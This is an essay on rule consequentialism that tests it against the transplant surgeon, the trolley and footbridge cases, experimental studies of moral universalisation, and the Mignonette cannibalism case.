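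Sue might add that the surgeon has benefited all her life from other people's acceptance of the rule, so it would be unfair for her to make an exception for herself. Many people would find this more satisfying than an appeal to a basic fact. But it makes fairness a source of reasons in its own right, and a rule consequentialist who wants to explain fairness through the best code cannot also base the code on fairness.

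### Could the theory be about what morality is for?

Copp (2020), in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, answers Smart by reinterpreting rule consequentialism. Copp thinks it is better understood as a "second-order" theory, which rests on a view about the nature and point of morality and could help us decide between act consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue theory. We usually treat it as a rival to those theories.

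Copp (1995) gives some idea of what such a view might be. He argued that any society needs a moral code if its members are to live together successfully, and that it would be rational for a society to choose one. He used this to explain when moral standards are justified. If something like this is true, a surgeon who asks whether the killing is wrong is asking what a justified code requires. There would be no deeper *moral* standard that her refusal could fail to meet, so it would be odd to accuse her of worshipping the code for following it.

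Smart anticipated a move of this kind. He wrote that if his opponents wanted to restrict the word "morality" to something narrower, they could have the word. He was asking how it would be most rational to act. Copp's approach can therefore help someone who wants to know why moral wrongness should depend on rules. But someone who accepts all of that may still ask what reason she has to be moral on this occasion, when morality requires her to let three people die.

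### Giving the surgeon her own ranking of outcomes

Suikkanen tries to supply the missing reason by using two rankings of outcomes, one of which depends on who is acting.

The first ranking is the same for everybody. An outcome is better the more well-being it contains, perhaps with extra weight for the worst off or for goods such as knowledge. Suikkanen assigns this ranking to an impartial observer, an imaginary person who has no attachments and never acts. This observer would have most reason to prefer the code whose general adoption would be best, so the ranking selects the ideal code as ordinary rule consequentialism does.

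Each person who has to act has her own ranking of outcomes. Everything that makes an outcome better relative to the observer makes it better relative to her, but it is also good relative to her that she does something that displays a virtue. The same outcome can therefore be better relative to the surgeon than relative to a colleague in the next room.

The ideal code shapes this personal ranking by determining which traits are virtues. Suikkanen, following Hooker, says that a virtue must meet two conditions. First, it must have good effects in favourable circumstances, where other people have it too. The traits that meet this condition are the dispositions people would have if they had internalised the ideal code. Second, a virtue must be desirable in the world as it is, both for the person who has it and for those around her.

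Finally, the right act is the one that brings about the most value in the agent's own ranking. Suikkanen calls the theory a hybrid because it has the structure of act consequentialism, but the code still affects which acts are right by affecting the value of outcomes, and only in that way.

When the surgeon refuses, her purpose is to comply with the principle "do not kill". Suikkanen suggests that this displays the virtue of treating each person as an end. The trait passes the first test because patients would be too anxious to see a doctor if most people lacked it, and the second because it lets people feel safe now. But the refusal is right only if displaying this virtue is valuable enough to make up for the lives lost. Count each life as 1, and let *v* be the value, relative to the surgeon, of acting virtuously. The two options then come to

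refusing: 1 + *v*

killing: 3

The refusal is right if *v* is at least 2; otherwise, she must kill. If *n* patients needed organs instead of three, *v* would have to be at least *n* − 1. The friend on the desert island can likewise compare the value of being trustworthy with the additional good the hospital would do.

The hybrid removes the contradiction. Because the surgeon acts and the observer does not, she has a kind of reason that the observer lacks, so nobody has to say both that only well-being counts and that something else does. The hybrid also answers the charge of rule worship, since the surgeon follows the rule as part of a trait that is good for people.

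The theory does not fix the value of *v*, however. Suikkanen acknowledges that the hybrid would turn into act consequentialism if virtue had a very low value, and into rule consequentialism if it had a very high one. He proposes to find the right weight by testing it against our convictions about cases. As he points out, Hooker also leaves some weights open, such as the priority of the worst off, but the surgeon's case depends entirely on *v*. We cannot learn from the hybrid that she should refuse, because we must already be convinced of that to know that *v* is at least 2.

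The two rankings also imply that an impartial observer, who counts only the lives, has most reason to hope that the surgeon kills the young man, even though she would be acting wrongly. And if the young man asked the surgeon why she had spared him, a full answer would have to mention the value of her own virtue. Suikkanen could reply that this virtue consists in treating him as an end, so she need not be thinking about herself when she refuses. Still, something good about her action, rather than his claim to be left alone, outweighs the two additional deaths in the calculation.

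### The right surgeon and the wrong act

An act consequentialist needs only one ranking. On his view, the surgeon had most reason to kill, and her refusal was wrong. If he holds the two-level view, though, he can explain much of what we admire in her refusal.

He begins with the kind of surgeon it is good to have. Suppose that one surgeon in a hundred will have a real chance, once in her career, to save three people by secretly killing one. A surgeon who would never kill a patient then saves, on average, 0.02 fewer lives over her career, since she forgoes a net gain of two lives one time in a hundred. A surgeon prepared to kill would do better only if fewer than one in fifty such surgeons ever killed a patient by mistake, without saving anyone. Few surgeons could be trusted to be that reliable, so we have good reason to want ones who refuse without looking for exceptions.

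A surgeon with such a character will also refuse on the one occasion when killing would be best, and she may be unable to do otherwise. Card, discussing a judge who could prevent greater harm by condemning an innocent person, notes that an official with the best sort of character might not be able to bring himself to do it. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who would not need rules. The surgeon in the story has an archangel's knowledge on one night, but her teachers had to prepare her for all the nights when she would lack it.

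Sidgwick distinguished the usefulness of an act from the usefulness of praising it. Smart illustrated this with a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning man, who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. It would have been better to let Hitler drown. But even someone who knew this should praise the rescuer, because courage and kindness usually do great good, and the next person he saves might be Winston Churchill. The surgeon who lets three people die deserves similar praise if it will help keep surgeons trustworthy.

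Peter Railton applied the idea to a whole life. His "sophisticated consequentialist" can love people for their own sake and does not weigh the consequences of every act, but would change how he lived if he came to believe that another way of living was morally better. Railton accepts that such a person will sometimes act wrongly even when he acts from the best disposition he could have, because another act would have had better consequences.

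Parfit called this combination blameless wrongdoing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where act consequentialism was the dominant moral theory, according to *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics* (2020). His example is Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. An act consequentialist must say that she acts wrongly, but need not blame her, because she acts out of love for her child and things would go worse if she lost that love. Similarly, the surgeon did the wrong thing, and three people died as a result, but she acted from motives that it would have been wrong for her to give up.

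The two-level view also offers an explanation of why we feel certain that the surgeon was right to refuse. The upbringing that makes people trustworthy also makes the thought of killing a patient repellent to them, even when killing would be best. We would therefore be convinced that the surgeon should refuse whether or not the conviction was true. This seriously challenges Sue, who treats the conviction as evidence. She can reply that people also acquire their concern for strangers through upbringing, and that an act consequentialist does not distrust that concern because of its origin. But he has a more specific explanation of why firm rules should mislead us in rare cases, and Sue needs a reason to think that this is not one of them.

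Hooker's main complaint is that this view separates wrongness from blame. Alastair Norcross had discussed a simple way to connect the two, on which an act is wrong if and only if punishing the agent would do the most good. Norcross objected that two people might do the same thing in the same circumstances, yet punishing only one of them might be useful. One would then have acted wrongly and the other not, which is absurd.

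Hooker's revised criterion is that an act is wrong if it would do the most good to punish, or at least blame, more or less *any* competent adult who does it. Blaming surgeons who kill their patients would protect people, and blaming surgeons who refuse to kill would endanger people, so the killing is wrong and the refusal is not. This is already a rule consequentialist criterion. It also gives Hooker part of an answer to Card and Law, because anyone who believes that wrongness and blame are connected has a motive for judging acts by rules that doesn't come from a desire to maximise the good. A defender of the two-level view will deny that they are connected and use the surgeon's case to explain why.

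### Judging acts, characters and blame separately

An act consequentialist could blame people whenever they fail to do the best act, but he would then be blaming the surgeon who refuses to kill for having the character he wanted her to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it much more reasonable for him to blame people when they break the rules he has recommended for making decisions. By that standard, the surgeon who refuses is blameless, and a surgeon who kills the young man to save the other three deserves blame even though she did the right thing.

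Global consequentialists, whose view was named by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, go further and judge everything by its consequences, including acts, rules, motives and blame itself. They compare each thing only with its own alternatives. The best act may therefore be to kill, even if the best character is that of someone who would refuse, and whether to blame someone for refusing depends only on what the blame would achieve.

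Roger Crisp, Bart Streumer and Gerald Lang have argued that global consequentialism leads to paradoxes. A global consequentialist wants the surgeon to use the best decision procedure, which will lead her to refuse to kill, but he also wants her to kill. Blame makes the problem worse. If she refuses and blaming her would do the most good, he must approve of blaming her for following the procedure he recommended. If she kills and condemning her would deter reckless surgeons, he must approve of blaming her for the act his theory required.

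Julia Driver has replied to this objection, as have de Lazari-Radek and Singer. The case for their side is that these verdicts answer different questions, so they can differ without conflicting. A football coach might train her goalkeeper to dive for penalties because that saves the most shots. If a penalty then comes straight down the middle, we can say without paradox that it would have been best for him to stand still, that it was best to train him to dive, and that it would be pointless to scold him.

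A global consequentialist can say that we should blame someone without implying that she did anything wrong. Courts already do something similar when they hold a manufacturer liable for an accident that it took every reasonable care to prevent, because the practice makes products safer. But we expect more of blame than of legal liability, and blame loses much of its point if the person blamed can dismiss it. A surgeon who accepted the theory could agree that it was useful for others to blame her and still see no reason to feel guilty.

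The comparison with the goalkeeper also works better after the event than before it. He did not know where the ball would go, and should have stood still if he had, but the surgeon knows what will happen if she refuses. Suppose that, while the young man is still in the waiting room, she asks a colleague who holds the two-level view what she ought to do. If he tells her which act he believes is right, he will tell her to kill. If he wants her to remain a surgeon who refuses, he may have to keep that belief to himself. His theory might even require him to, since giving advice also has consequences.

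## A runaway trolley, a lever and a footbridge

Many people who would forbid the surgeon to kill one patient to save three also think that killing one person to save several is sometimes right. If they are correct, the best code cannot simply forbid killing. A rule consequentialist has to say where the ban ends, and why it would do the most good for people to accept a ban that ends there.

Foot gave the best-known example in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it onto one of two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed (quoted in Lillehammer 2023). She thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of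 us would be appalled at the judge. She argued that the driver will injure people whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can, whereas the judge, like the surgeon, would injure one person in order to help others.

Thomson turned the tram into a trolley and changed the story so that this explanation no longer worked. The driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to a switch. If she throws it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one workman. If she does nothing, the trolley will kill five, but she will only have let them die. By Foot's reasoning, she must leave the switch alone, just as the surgeon must not operate. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, though morality does not require her to.

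In another version there is no switch, and the bystander is on a footbridge over the track. A heavy man is leaning over the railing, and his body would stop the trolley if she pushed him off. Everyone Thomson asked thought pushing him would be wrong. Thomson also imagined a side track that loops back and joins the main track on the far side of the five. If the bystander throws the switch, the trolley will kill the one workman on the loop, who is large enough to stop it. Without him, it would go round the loop and reach the five from behind. Some people feel more uneasy about throwing the switch here, but Thomson did not believe that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference.

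### How many people agree

Most philosophers who have an opinion would throw the switch. PhilPeople's *Trolley problem* reports how 1,736 respondents answered in a 2020 survey of philosophers. About 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards switching, and 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards not switching. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought there was no fact of the matter.

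People mostly agree about pulling the lever but not about pushing the man off the footbridge. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley judgements among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, reports that about four-fifths of participants in earlier research approved of pulling the lever, but only about half thought it right to push the man. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but its strength varied substantially. In two more recent experiments, described in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, participants also favoured the sacrifice more often in side-track cases than in footbridge cases.

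If about half of people would approve of pushing the man, a theory that forbids it doesn't match a nearly universal conviction. The surgeon's case is a better test, since 92 per cent of Mikhail's subjects rejected the transplant. Even experts' judgements about trolleys are somewhat unstable. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist* describes an earlier experiment in which the order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other academics. Rule consequentialists who test their theory against moral convictions, as Hooker does, should therefore not worry much about small mismatches in trolley cases. But they need to explain why so many people who would pull a lever would refuse to push the man.

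### Three rules for the code

Suppose the best code must contain one of three rules about killing innocent people to save others. The absolute rule is never to do it. The numbers rule is to do it whenever fewer people will die as a result. The redirection rule allows it only when people turn an existing threat from a larger group onto a smaller one, without using anyone as a means of saving others.

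The numbers rule would save the most lives if people did not react to it. The absolute rule would save the fewest, since it would keep the bystander from touching the switch. It also gives Foot's driver no guidance, because he will kill somebody whichever way he steers. The redirection rule would save some of the lives that the absolute rule would lose, and perhaps more than the rarity of runaway trolleys suggests, because people can redirect other threats too. Foot mentioned a pilot who steers a falling aeroplane towards a less inhabited area. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, adds floods and unmanned missiles that people could divert from a large city towards a country town.

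The numbers rule would cause the most fear. It permits surgeons to kill for organs, so patients would have the same reasons to be afraid as under the permissive code for surgeons. Under the redirection rule, people are at risk only if they are near a danger that already threatens somebody else, and they are more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one. William FitzPatrick, whose view Lillehammer summarises, defends turning the trolley by appealing to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces. A rule consequentialist could agree and add that a risk everyone shares in this way is unlikely to frighten anyone very much.

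The redirection rule is also harder to abuse than the numbers rule. Kamm describes a driver who turns his trolley away from five people only because the one man on the other track is his enemy. The redirection rule would permit this. But someone who wanted to use it to excuse a murder would have to wait until a runaway trolley was heading for several other people, whereas under the numbers rule he would have an excuse whenever his victim's organs could save enough patients.

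It is less clear how easily people would learn the redirection rule. The absolute rule is the easiest to teach. The numbers rule is short, but people who accept it must be willing to kill with their own hands and able to predict who will die if they do not. Philosophers have tried for more than fifty years to say exactly what the redirection rule permits. Yet people in many countries make roughly this distinction without studying the matter, which suggests it comes easily to them.

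A rule consequentialist has to be careful with this evidence. When Hooker considers how hard a code would be to teach, he ignores any difficulty caused by existing moral beliefs, so he must also ignore any ease they cause. The ease with which people draw the line today is therefore irrelevant if they draw it because their parents taught it to them, but it counts if they draw it because of something in human nature. If it does count, the best code would match our intuitions partly because those intuitions make it easy to teach, and the match would be weaker evidence for the theory.

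| Rule | Lives saved, before side effects | Fear | Room for abuse | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Fewest | Least | Least | Easiest |
| Numbers | Most | Most | Most | Short, but hard to apply and live by |
| Redirection | In between | Little | Some | Probably easy in clear cases, hard in odd ones |

The redirection rule looks like the best compromise. It gives the usual answers about the bystander's switch, the footbridge and the surgeon. It also forbids the hospital in one of Foot's cases from saving five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient in another room. The hospital wouldn't be using the sixth patient, but the fumes would be a new threat, not a redirected one. Foot's and Thomson's intuitions agree with that verdict, and perhaps most people's do too.

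### Trouble on the loop

The redirection rule gives conflicting directions about the loop. The bystander would be redirecting an existing threat, which the rule allows, but she would also be using the workman, which it forbids. Under a test Thomson proposed for such cases, an agent uses one person to save five only if she could not have saved them had that person vanished just before she acted. The surgeon needs the young man's body, so the surgeon would be using him. A bystander at an ordinary switch doesn't need the workman, because she could still save the five if the side track were empty. On the loop, the five will die unless the trolley hits the workman.

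If the rule forbids using people even when the agent is redirecting a threat, it forbids throwing the switch on the loop, so whether five people live depends on Thomson's extra bit of track. If the rule drops the ban on using people, it may permit pushing the heavy man off the footbridge. Thomson pointed out that pushing him also makes a trolley that threatened five people threaten one instead.

Thomson had already suggested in 1976 that the line could be drawn by whether the agent acts on the threat or on a person (quoted in Mahon 2021, *Murderer At The Switch*). The bystander on the loop acts on the trolley, while the one on the footbridge acts on the man. In 1985 Thomson refined this into the claim that one may redirect a threat on to fewer people so long as the means do not themselves infringe an important right of the person who will die. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights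 even if he lands safely, whereas turning a trolley on to an empty track wrongs nobody.

This version needs revising, because the bystander could make the man fall just by wobbling the handrail, and wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody either. Thomson replied that the means include everything the agent must bring about by wobbling it, such as the man's fall. Mahon finds the whole explanation weak, because if the bystander infringes the workman's right not to be killed, it can hardly matter to the workman that she has respected his right not to be pushed.

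A rule consequentialist might explain the line between acting on a threat and acting on a person by appealing to people's concern about who may physically interfere with them. A rule that protects their bodies from being used in other people's rescue plans would reassure them in hospitals as well as on bridges. Liezl van Zyl, another contributor to Lillehammer's collection, argues that a bystander who turns the trolley on the loop need not view the workman as an object or a means, even though his death is causally necessary. That may help a theory which assesses what people are like once they have internalised a code, because someone who would throw the switch on the loop need not be the sort of person who sees strangers as a supply of organs.

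But hardly anyone will ever face a loop case. Two codes that differ only about loop cases would have practically the same consequences, so Hooker would have to prefer whichever is closer to conventional morality. If conventional morality allows the bystander to throw the switch, his theory will too, but only for that reason.

### Does fear explain the line?

The same difficulty affects the footbridge case, though less severely. Suppose that once a year, in a country of 50 million people, someone has a chance to save three others from a trolley by pushing a fourth off a bridge. A rule that allowed this would save a net two lives a year. If each survivor lives another forty years, the gain is 80 years of life, or about 700,000 hours. Spread over the whole population, that is about fifty seconds per person.

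Very little dread would therefore cancel the gain. If a year's worry about footbridges were as bad for the average inhabitant as losing a minute of life, the rule would do more harm than good. But an annual risk of 1 in 50 million may not worry anybody, and most people would probably forget that the rule existed. Nobody could measure dread finely enough to tell whether the rule does more harm than good, so someone who is sure that pushing the man is wrong can't have based her confidence on such an estimate.

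The surgeon's case was different because hospitals treat many people who might die if they stayed away. A rule consequentialist can use this difference, because people learn a general rule against using others rather than a separate one for footbridges. The general rule's main benefits come from hospitals, courts and laboratories, but it covers footbridges too. Similarly, the permission to redirect threats would be justified by its benefits when pilots, drivers and flood engineers use it, and would then apply to trolleys as well.

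This reasonably explains why the code would contain two general rules, but not quite why it would lack an exception allowing people to be used to stop runaway vehicles but for no other purpose. Such an exception would not frighten patients. If 600,000 children had to learn it each year, and each needed more than about seventy minutes, the total time would exceed the 80 years of life that the exception saved. But time spent learning isn't wasted, and a clause this short is unlikely to take an hour to learn.

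The risk of abuse is probably a better reason to leave out the exception. A murderer could push someone off a bridge and claim that he had seen a trolley coming. Since the exception would save only two lives a year, one or two such murders would cancel the benefit. Pushing may also damage trust more than pulling a lever does, since *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports that people cooperate even less with those who endorse a sacrifice when it involves personal force. So the best code may well forbid pushing, but the theory's case for forbidding it would be slim, while many people feel that pushing is far from permissible.

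Asking what people would choose if they did not know where they would be standing does not help either, because pushing the heavy man would improve their chance of survival exactly as much as turning the trolley would.

### Explanations that start from the victim

Most philosophers who reject consequentialism look for the explanation in what the agent does to the person who dies. Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to help is one version of the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. It fits the cases of the driver and the surgeon well, but it is harder to square with the case of the bystander, who does harm if she throws the switch and only allows it if she doesn't. In an essay that Lillehammer summarises, Woollard concludes that the distinction is sound but that we need further ones to explain all the trolley cases.

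Thomson eventually came to agree with Foot. In a 2008 article, she gave the bystander a third option: turning the trolley on to the bystander's own track. Thomson thought that if someone wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice herself, then, other things equal, she may do it only if she makes that sacrifice. So this bystander may not turn the trolley on to the workman. She does not have to turn it on to herself either, since morality does not require that much altruism, and so she may let the five die.

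Thomson then returned to the ordinary case, in which the bystander cannot sacrifice herself. If the bystander would not have given her own life, it seems indecent to make the workman give his. Mahon reports that Thomson's student Alex Friedman helped persuade her. Friedman had examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem and found that none worked. If the bystander may not throw the switch, the puzzle of why she may throw it but may not push the man disappears.

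Not everyone accepts the argument. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, points out that letting the five die is bad too. Most people think it is worse, and they have known all along that the workman does not consent. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, describes Thomson as reaching her conclusion about the three-option case by elimination, ruling out turning the trolley towards the workman and treating self-sacrifice as optional. Even if that reasoning works when the bystander could sacrifice herself, it does not by itself show that she may not act when she couldn't.

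A rule consequentialist can also reply to Thomson. A code that let people turn trolleys only if they would have been willing to die themselves would leave many more people dead, because few of us are that brave. The bystander also need not be exempting herself, since if she accepts the redirection rule, she accepts that other people may turn trolleys towards her when she is on the side track.

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is wrong to intend someone's death even as a means to a greater good, but it can be permissible to cause a death that one merely foresees. The surgeon supposedly intends the young man's death, while the bystander only foresees the workman's. Foot's poisonous gas case is a problem for this view because making the gas seems wrong even though the sixth patient's death would be a side effect. Kamm also doubts the doctrine. The driver who turns the trolley in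 order to kill his enemy intends a death, but Kamm thinks he may still turn it because five people will live if he does.

Kamm also shows that Foot's distinction would allow too much. In one case, the driver can avoid killing the five only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. The driver will kill people whatever he does, so on Foot's account he should kill the fewest. Kamm thinks that he may not press the button, and that using a mechanical device makes no difference. Whether he may kill someone depends on how he would do it, as well as on whether the alternative is killing or letting die.

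Kamm says that a constraint on harming people takes priority over producing a greater good, rather than being weighed against it. On one view she sets out, such constraints are rights, which correspond to duties that others owe the right-holder, and they reflect our conception of what persons are. Our concern for people's good comes into play only against this background. On this view, the heavy man may not be used to stop a trolley, however many people would benefit. He has this status whether or not anyone respects it. The five on the track have the same status, and they keep it even if they die because nobody may use him.

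An account like this must explain why turning the trolley is compatible with the workman's status. Lillehammer mentions Kamm's principle that goods are not justified if someone brings them about improperly. One could say that moving the trolley away from the five itself saves them, whereas pushing the man off the footbridge would save them only through something improper done to him. This is a start, but the loop case remains difficult.

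### What the heavy man could complain about

Explanations of this kind have an obvious advantage over rule consequentialism. Rule consequentialists can agree that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, but they seem to have the wrong reason. If the man saw the bystander coming, he would object that she had no right to use his body, and would hardly mention that the public might lose confidence in footbridges. Thomson wrote that the workman on the side track "did not volunteer his life", and that the bystander volunteered it for him. She thought this gave him some complaint even if the bystander was right to throw the switch.

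Rule consequentialists can reply that their theory does not tell anybody to think about public confidence. Someone who has internalised a rule against using people will refuse to push the man off the footbridge because doing so would kill him. She will not first calculate the effects of accepting the rule. Similarly, a tenant has to pay her rent because she signed a lease, while the reason to enforce leases at all is that few people would let their houses otherwise. These reasons do not compete, and a tenant who pays because she gave her word has not misunderstood the point of leases.

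This deals with the bystander's motives but not with the claim that pushing the man is wrong *because* the best code forbids it. We don't mind if the duty to pay rent depends on a useful institution and would disappear if leases stopped being useful, but many people object to the idea that a man's claim not to be thrown in front of a trolley is conditional in the same way.

The rule consequentialist might then include rights in the code. If the best code gives the heavy man a right that others not use his body, the bystander who pushes him violates *his* right, so his complaint is true and he has a special claim to make it. But he would still have the right only because of how people in general behave when they accept such rights, and he may think he would have it however they behaved.

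The survival lottery raised the same worry, since a rule consequentialist would have to approve of it on a planet where nobody feared or abused it. Suppose some people naturally had no such fear and could be trusted with permission to kill. Their best code would let the bystander push the man. The man would lose what a human being would lose, and he might protest in the same words, but the rule consequentialist would have to tell him that he had no complaint.

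Every moral theory makes some duties depend on facts. If trolleys did not hurt the people they hit, it would not be very wrong to push someone in front of one. That fact concerns what would happen to the person pushed. Whether other people worry about being sacrificed is a fact about them, and it is strange that he should lose his protection because they do not worry.

Hooker could answer that we formed our convictions among human beings and shouldn't trust them about creatures so different from us. His theory already sets aside people whose nature has been changed by technology. This answer has some merit, since few of us can imagine a society without dread, and we may be reading our own fears into the story. Still, Hooker defends his theory by how well it fits our firmest convictions. Some people are as sure that the man's complaint is about himself as they are that pushing him is wrong,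 and a theory that explains only the second conviction fits less well than one that explains both.

The other side also lacks a full explanation. Thomson admitted in 1985 that it was not clear to her why people may redirect a burden on to one person but usually may not make one die to save five. In 2008 she endorsed Foot's distinction, but wrote of the greater weight of duties not to harm, "I know of no thoroughly convincing account of its source" (quoted in Mahon). Kamm appeals to the status of persons to explain more, though a sceptic may feel that this mostly restates, in grander words, that other people may not use us. Rule consequentialists do offer a further explanation, and the two sides disagree largely about whether an explanation of the wrong kind is better than none.

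### What if everyone did that?

The wrong-reasons objection assumes that ordinary people do not think about killing as rule consequentialists do. Psychologists have recently tested how far people think this way about wrongdoing in general. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked whether people judge an act by imagining what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. They called this universalisation.

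They concentrated on cases in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In their main story, twenty people are fishing at a lake when a powerful new hook goes on sale. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three of them use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. A man called John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In another, they would all like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the lake.

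John's act has the same harmless consequences in both versions, so an act consequentialist should judge it the same way in each, but the 608 participants did not. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76 per cent found John's use of it acceptable, compared with 44 per cent when they all wanted it. In another experiment, with 250 participants, everybody at the lake was interested in the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. John's use of it was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants if no number of hooks could harm the fish, and to 51 per cent if more than five hooks would destroy the fish. People were therefore responding to what would happen if everyone used the hook, not just to the fact that others refrained.

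Levine and colleagues expressed their hypothesis as a formula for the probability that someone will find an act acceptable:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*)).

Here *U*(0) is how well things go if nobody does the act, and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all *n* people who would like to do it do. *τ* measures how much the difference between the two matters to people, and *β* reflects any general tendency to approve or disapprove. If things would go much worse if all *n* people did it, *U*(0) − *U*(*n*) is large and *P* is close to zero.

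The formula describes some people much better than others. When 350 participants judged the fishing story with six different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found John's act acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell mainly once enough people were interested that the fish would die. Levine and colleagues also tested children aged four to eleven with a similar story about taking stones from a path. In their answers to the first version they heard, children were more likely to approve when nobody else wanted a stone. But 79 per cent of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to both.

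Another experiment tested whose welfare people consider. This time John ran a tour boat, and a new motor oil would help him however many people used it. Widespread use, however, would kill the fish that others depended on. Participants were again less willing to let him use the oil when everyone wanted it. They were considering the whole group's losses, as a rule consequentialist would, and not only whether John's plan would defeat itself.

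Later experiments extended this to breaking rules. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, showed 49 people clips from a video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line. On some of the 39 maps, everybody could leave the line without trouble, while on others they would collide and hold one another up. Participants considered what would happen if everybody left the line as well as the actual benefits and harms, and universalisation helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of them. In one clip, the queue-jumper made the group better off overall, but people still thought he was wrong, apparently because everyone doing the same would have caused chaos.

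*How universal is universalization?* reports similar results, though of varying strength, from 2,652 participants in 20 countries. Imagining what eight people would do in a free-for-all is complicated, and *How do People Universalize?* compares several accounts of the short cuts people might take.

These experiments show that many people without philosophical training judge an act by what would happen if everyone were permitted to do it. They do not show that these people are rule consequentialists, because someone who asks "what if everyone did that?" might be looking for the rule with the best consequences or for one that everybody could agree to. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, classifies universalisation as contractualist thinking, which treats morality as a matter of mutually beneficial agreement.

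The evidence about violence is less encouraging for rule consequentialists. In their first experiment, Levine and colleagues gave participants short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing and asked which explanations of the wrong were convincing. For acts such as hitting someone, 90 per cent accepted "because that harmed someone", and 52 per cent accepted that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. Levine and colleagues themselves say that punching a person is wrong, but not because of what would happen if everybody did it.

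Their formula would not distinguish the lever from the footbridge either. Turning a trolley from three people on to one saves a net two lives, and so does pushing a heavy man off a bridge to save three. If we count only these lives, *U*(*n*) is greater than *U*(0) in both cases, and people who universalise should be equally ready to approve of both. To disapprove of only the push, they would have to think that a general willingness to push would make people much more afraid than a general willingness to pull levers. Participants were not asked about this in any of these experiments.

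## The shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy

The thought experiments about the surgeon and the bystander at the switch stipulate who will live and who will die, but Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens had to guess. On 5 July 1884 a storm wrecked their yacht, the *Mignonette*, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They escaped in an open boat with a third sailor, Brooks, and the seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker. They had two tins of turnips and no water except the rain they could catch in their oilskin capes.

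On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which lasted until the twelfth. On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested sacrificing somebody, apparently Parker, to save the rest. Brooks disagreed, and nobody consulted Parker. On 24 July Dudley proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused. Dudley and Stephens spoke of their families and said it would be better to kill the boy.

No ship appeared the next day. Parker lay in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking sea water. Dudley said a prayer asking forgiveness, told Parker that his time had come, and killed him with a knife. All three men, including Brooks, lived on his body until a passing ship picked them up four days later.

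The law report *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) gives these facts as the jury found them. The jurors also found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. They left five judges to decide whether the killing was murder. The judges held that it was and sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

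One person died and three lived, as in the surgeon's case. But the young man at the clinic would have lived if the surgeon had spared him, whereas Parker and the three sailors would probably all have died if they had spared Parker. An act consequentialist therefore has an even stronger case for this killing than for the surgeon's.

### Why the judges rejected necessity

The prisoners' lawyers argued that necessity justified the killing. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, answered them in the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. Francis Bacon had written that a drowning man may push another off a plank to save himself, but Coleridge found that the other authorities used "necessity" to mean self-defence, and Parker had attacked nobody.

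Several of Coleridge's further reasons concern what would happen if the law accepted necessity as an excuse for killing. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The man who decided that a killing was necessary would be the man it saved. He would also choose the victim, and these men had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". Coleridge feared that other killers would use the excuse as a "legal cloak". His colleague Mr Justice Grove added that if no ship had come in time, two of the three survivors could have killed the third with the same excuse, and the stronger of those two could then have killed the weaker.

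A rule consequentialist can adopt all these reasons. If people generally accepted a rule permitting such killings, nobody in a lifeboat could safely fall asleep, and people who needed to row and bail together would watch one another instead.

A calculation supports Coleridge's worry about who is to judge. Let *p* be the chance that a ship comes while all four are still alive, and *q* the chance that it comes later, but soon enough to save men who have eaten. If they kill nobody, the expected number of survivors is 4*p*. If they kill one, it is 3(*p* + *q*). Killing saves more lives on average only if *q* is greater than *p*/3. But a man who knows that he will not be the victim raises his own chance of survival from *p* to *p* + *q*, so he gains whenever *q* is above zero. If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 6 per cent, killing reduces the expected number of survivors from 1.2 to 1.08, yet it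 raises his chance from 30 to 36 per cent.

The jury found no reasonable prospect of relief, so *p* was small and Dudley's killing may well have passed the test. A rule consequentialist can still condemn it, because the code must guide everyone in a lifeboat, including people with a motive to exaggerate the danger. Coleridge's attempt to show that the killing was pointless is less convincing. He said that a ship might have come the next day or not at all, and that in either case the killing would have been "unnecessary and profitless". He did not consider rescue on the fourth day, which is when a ship came.

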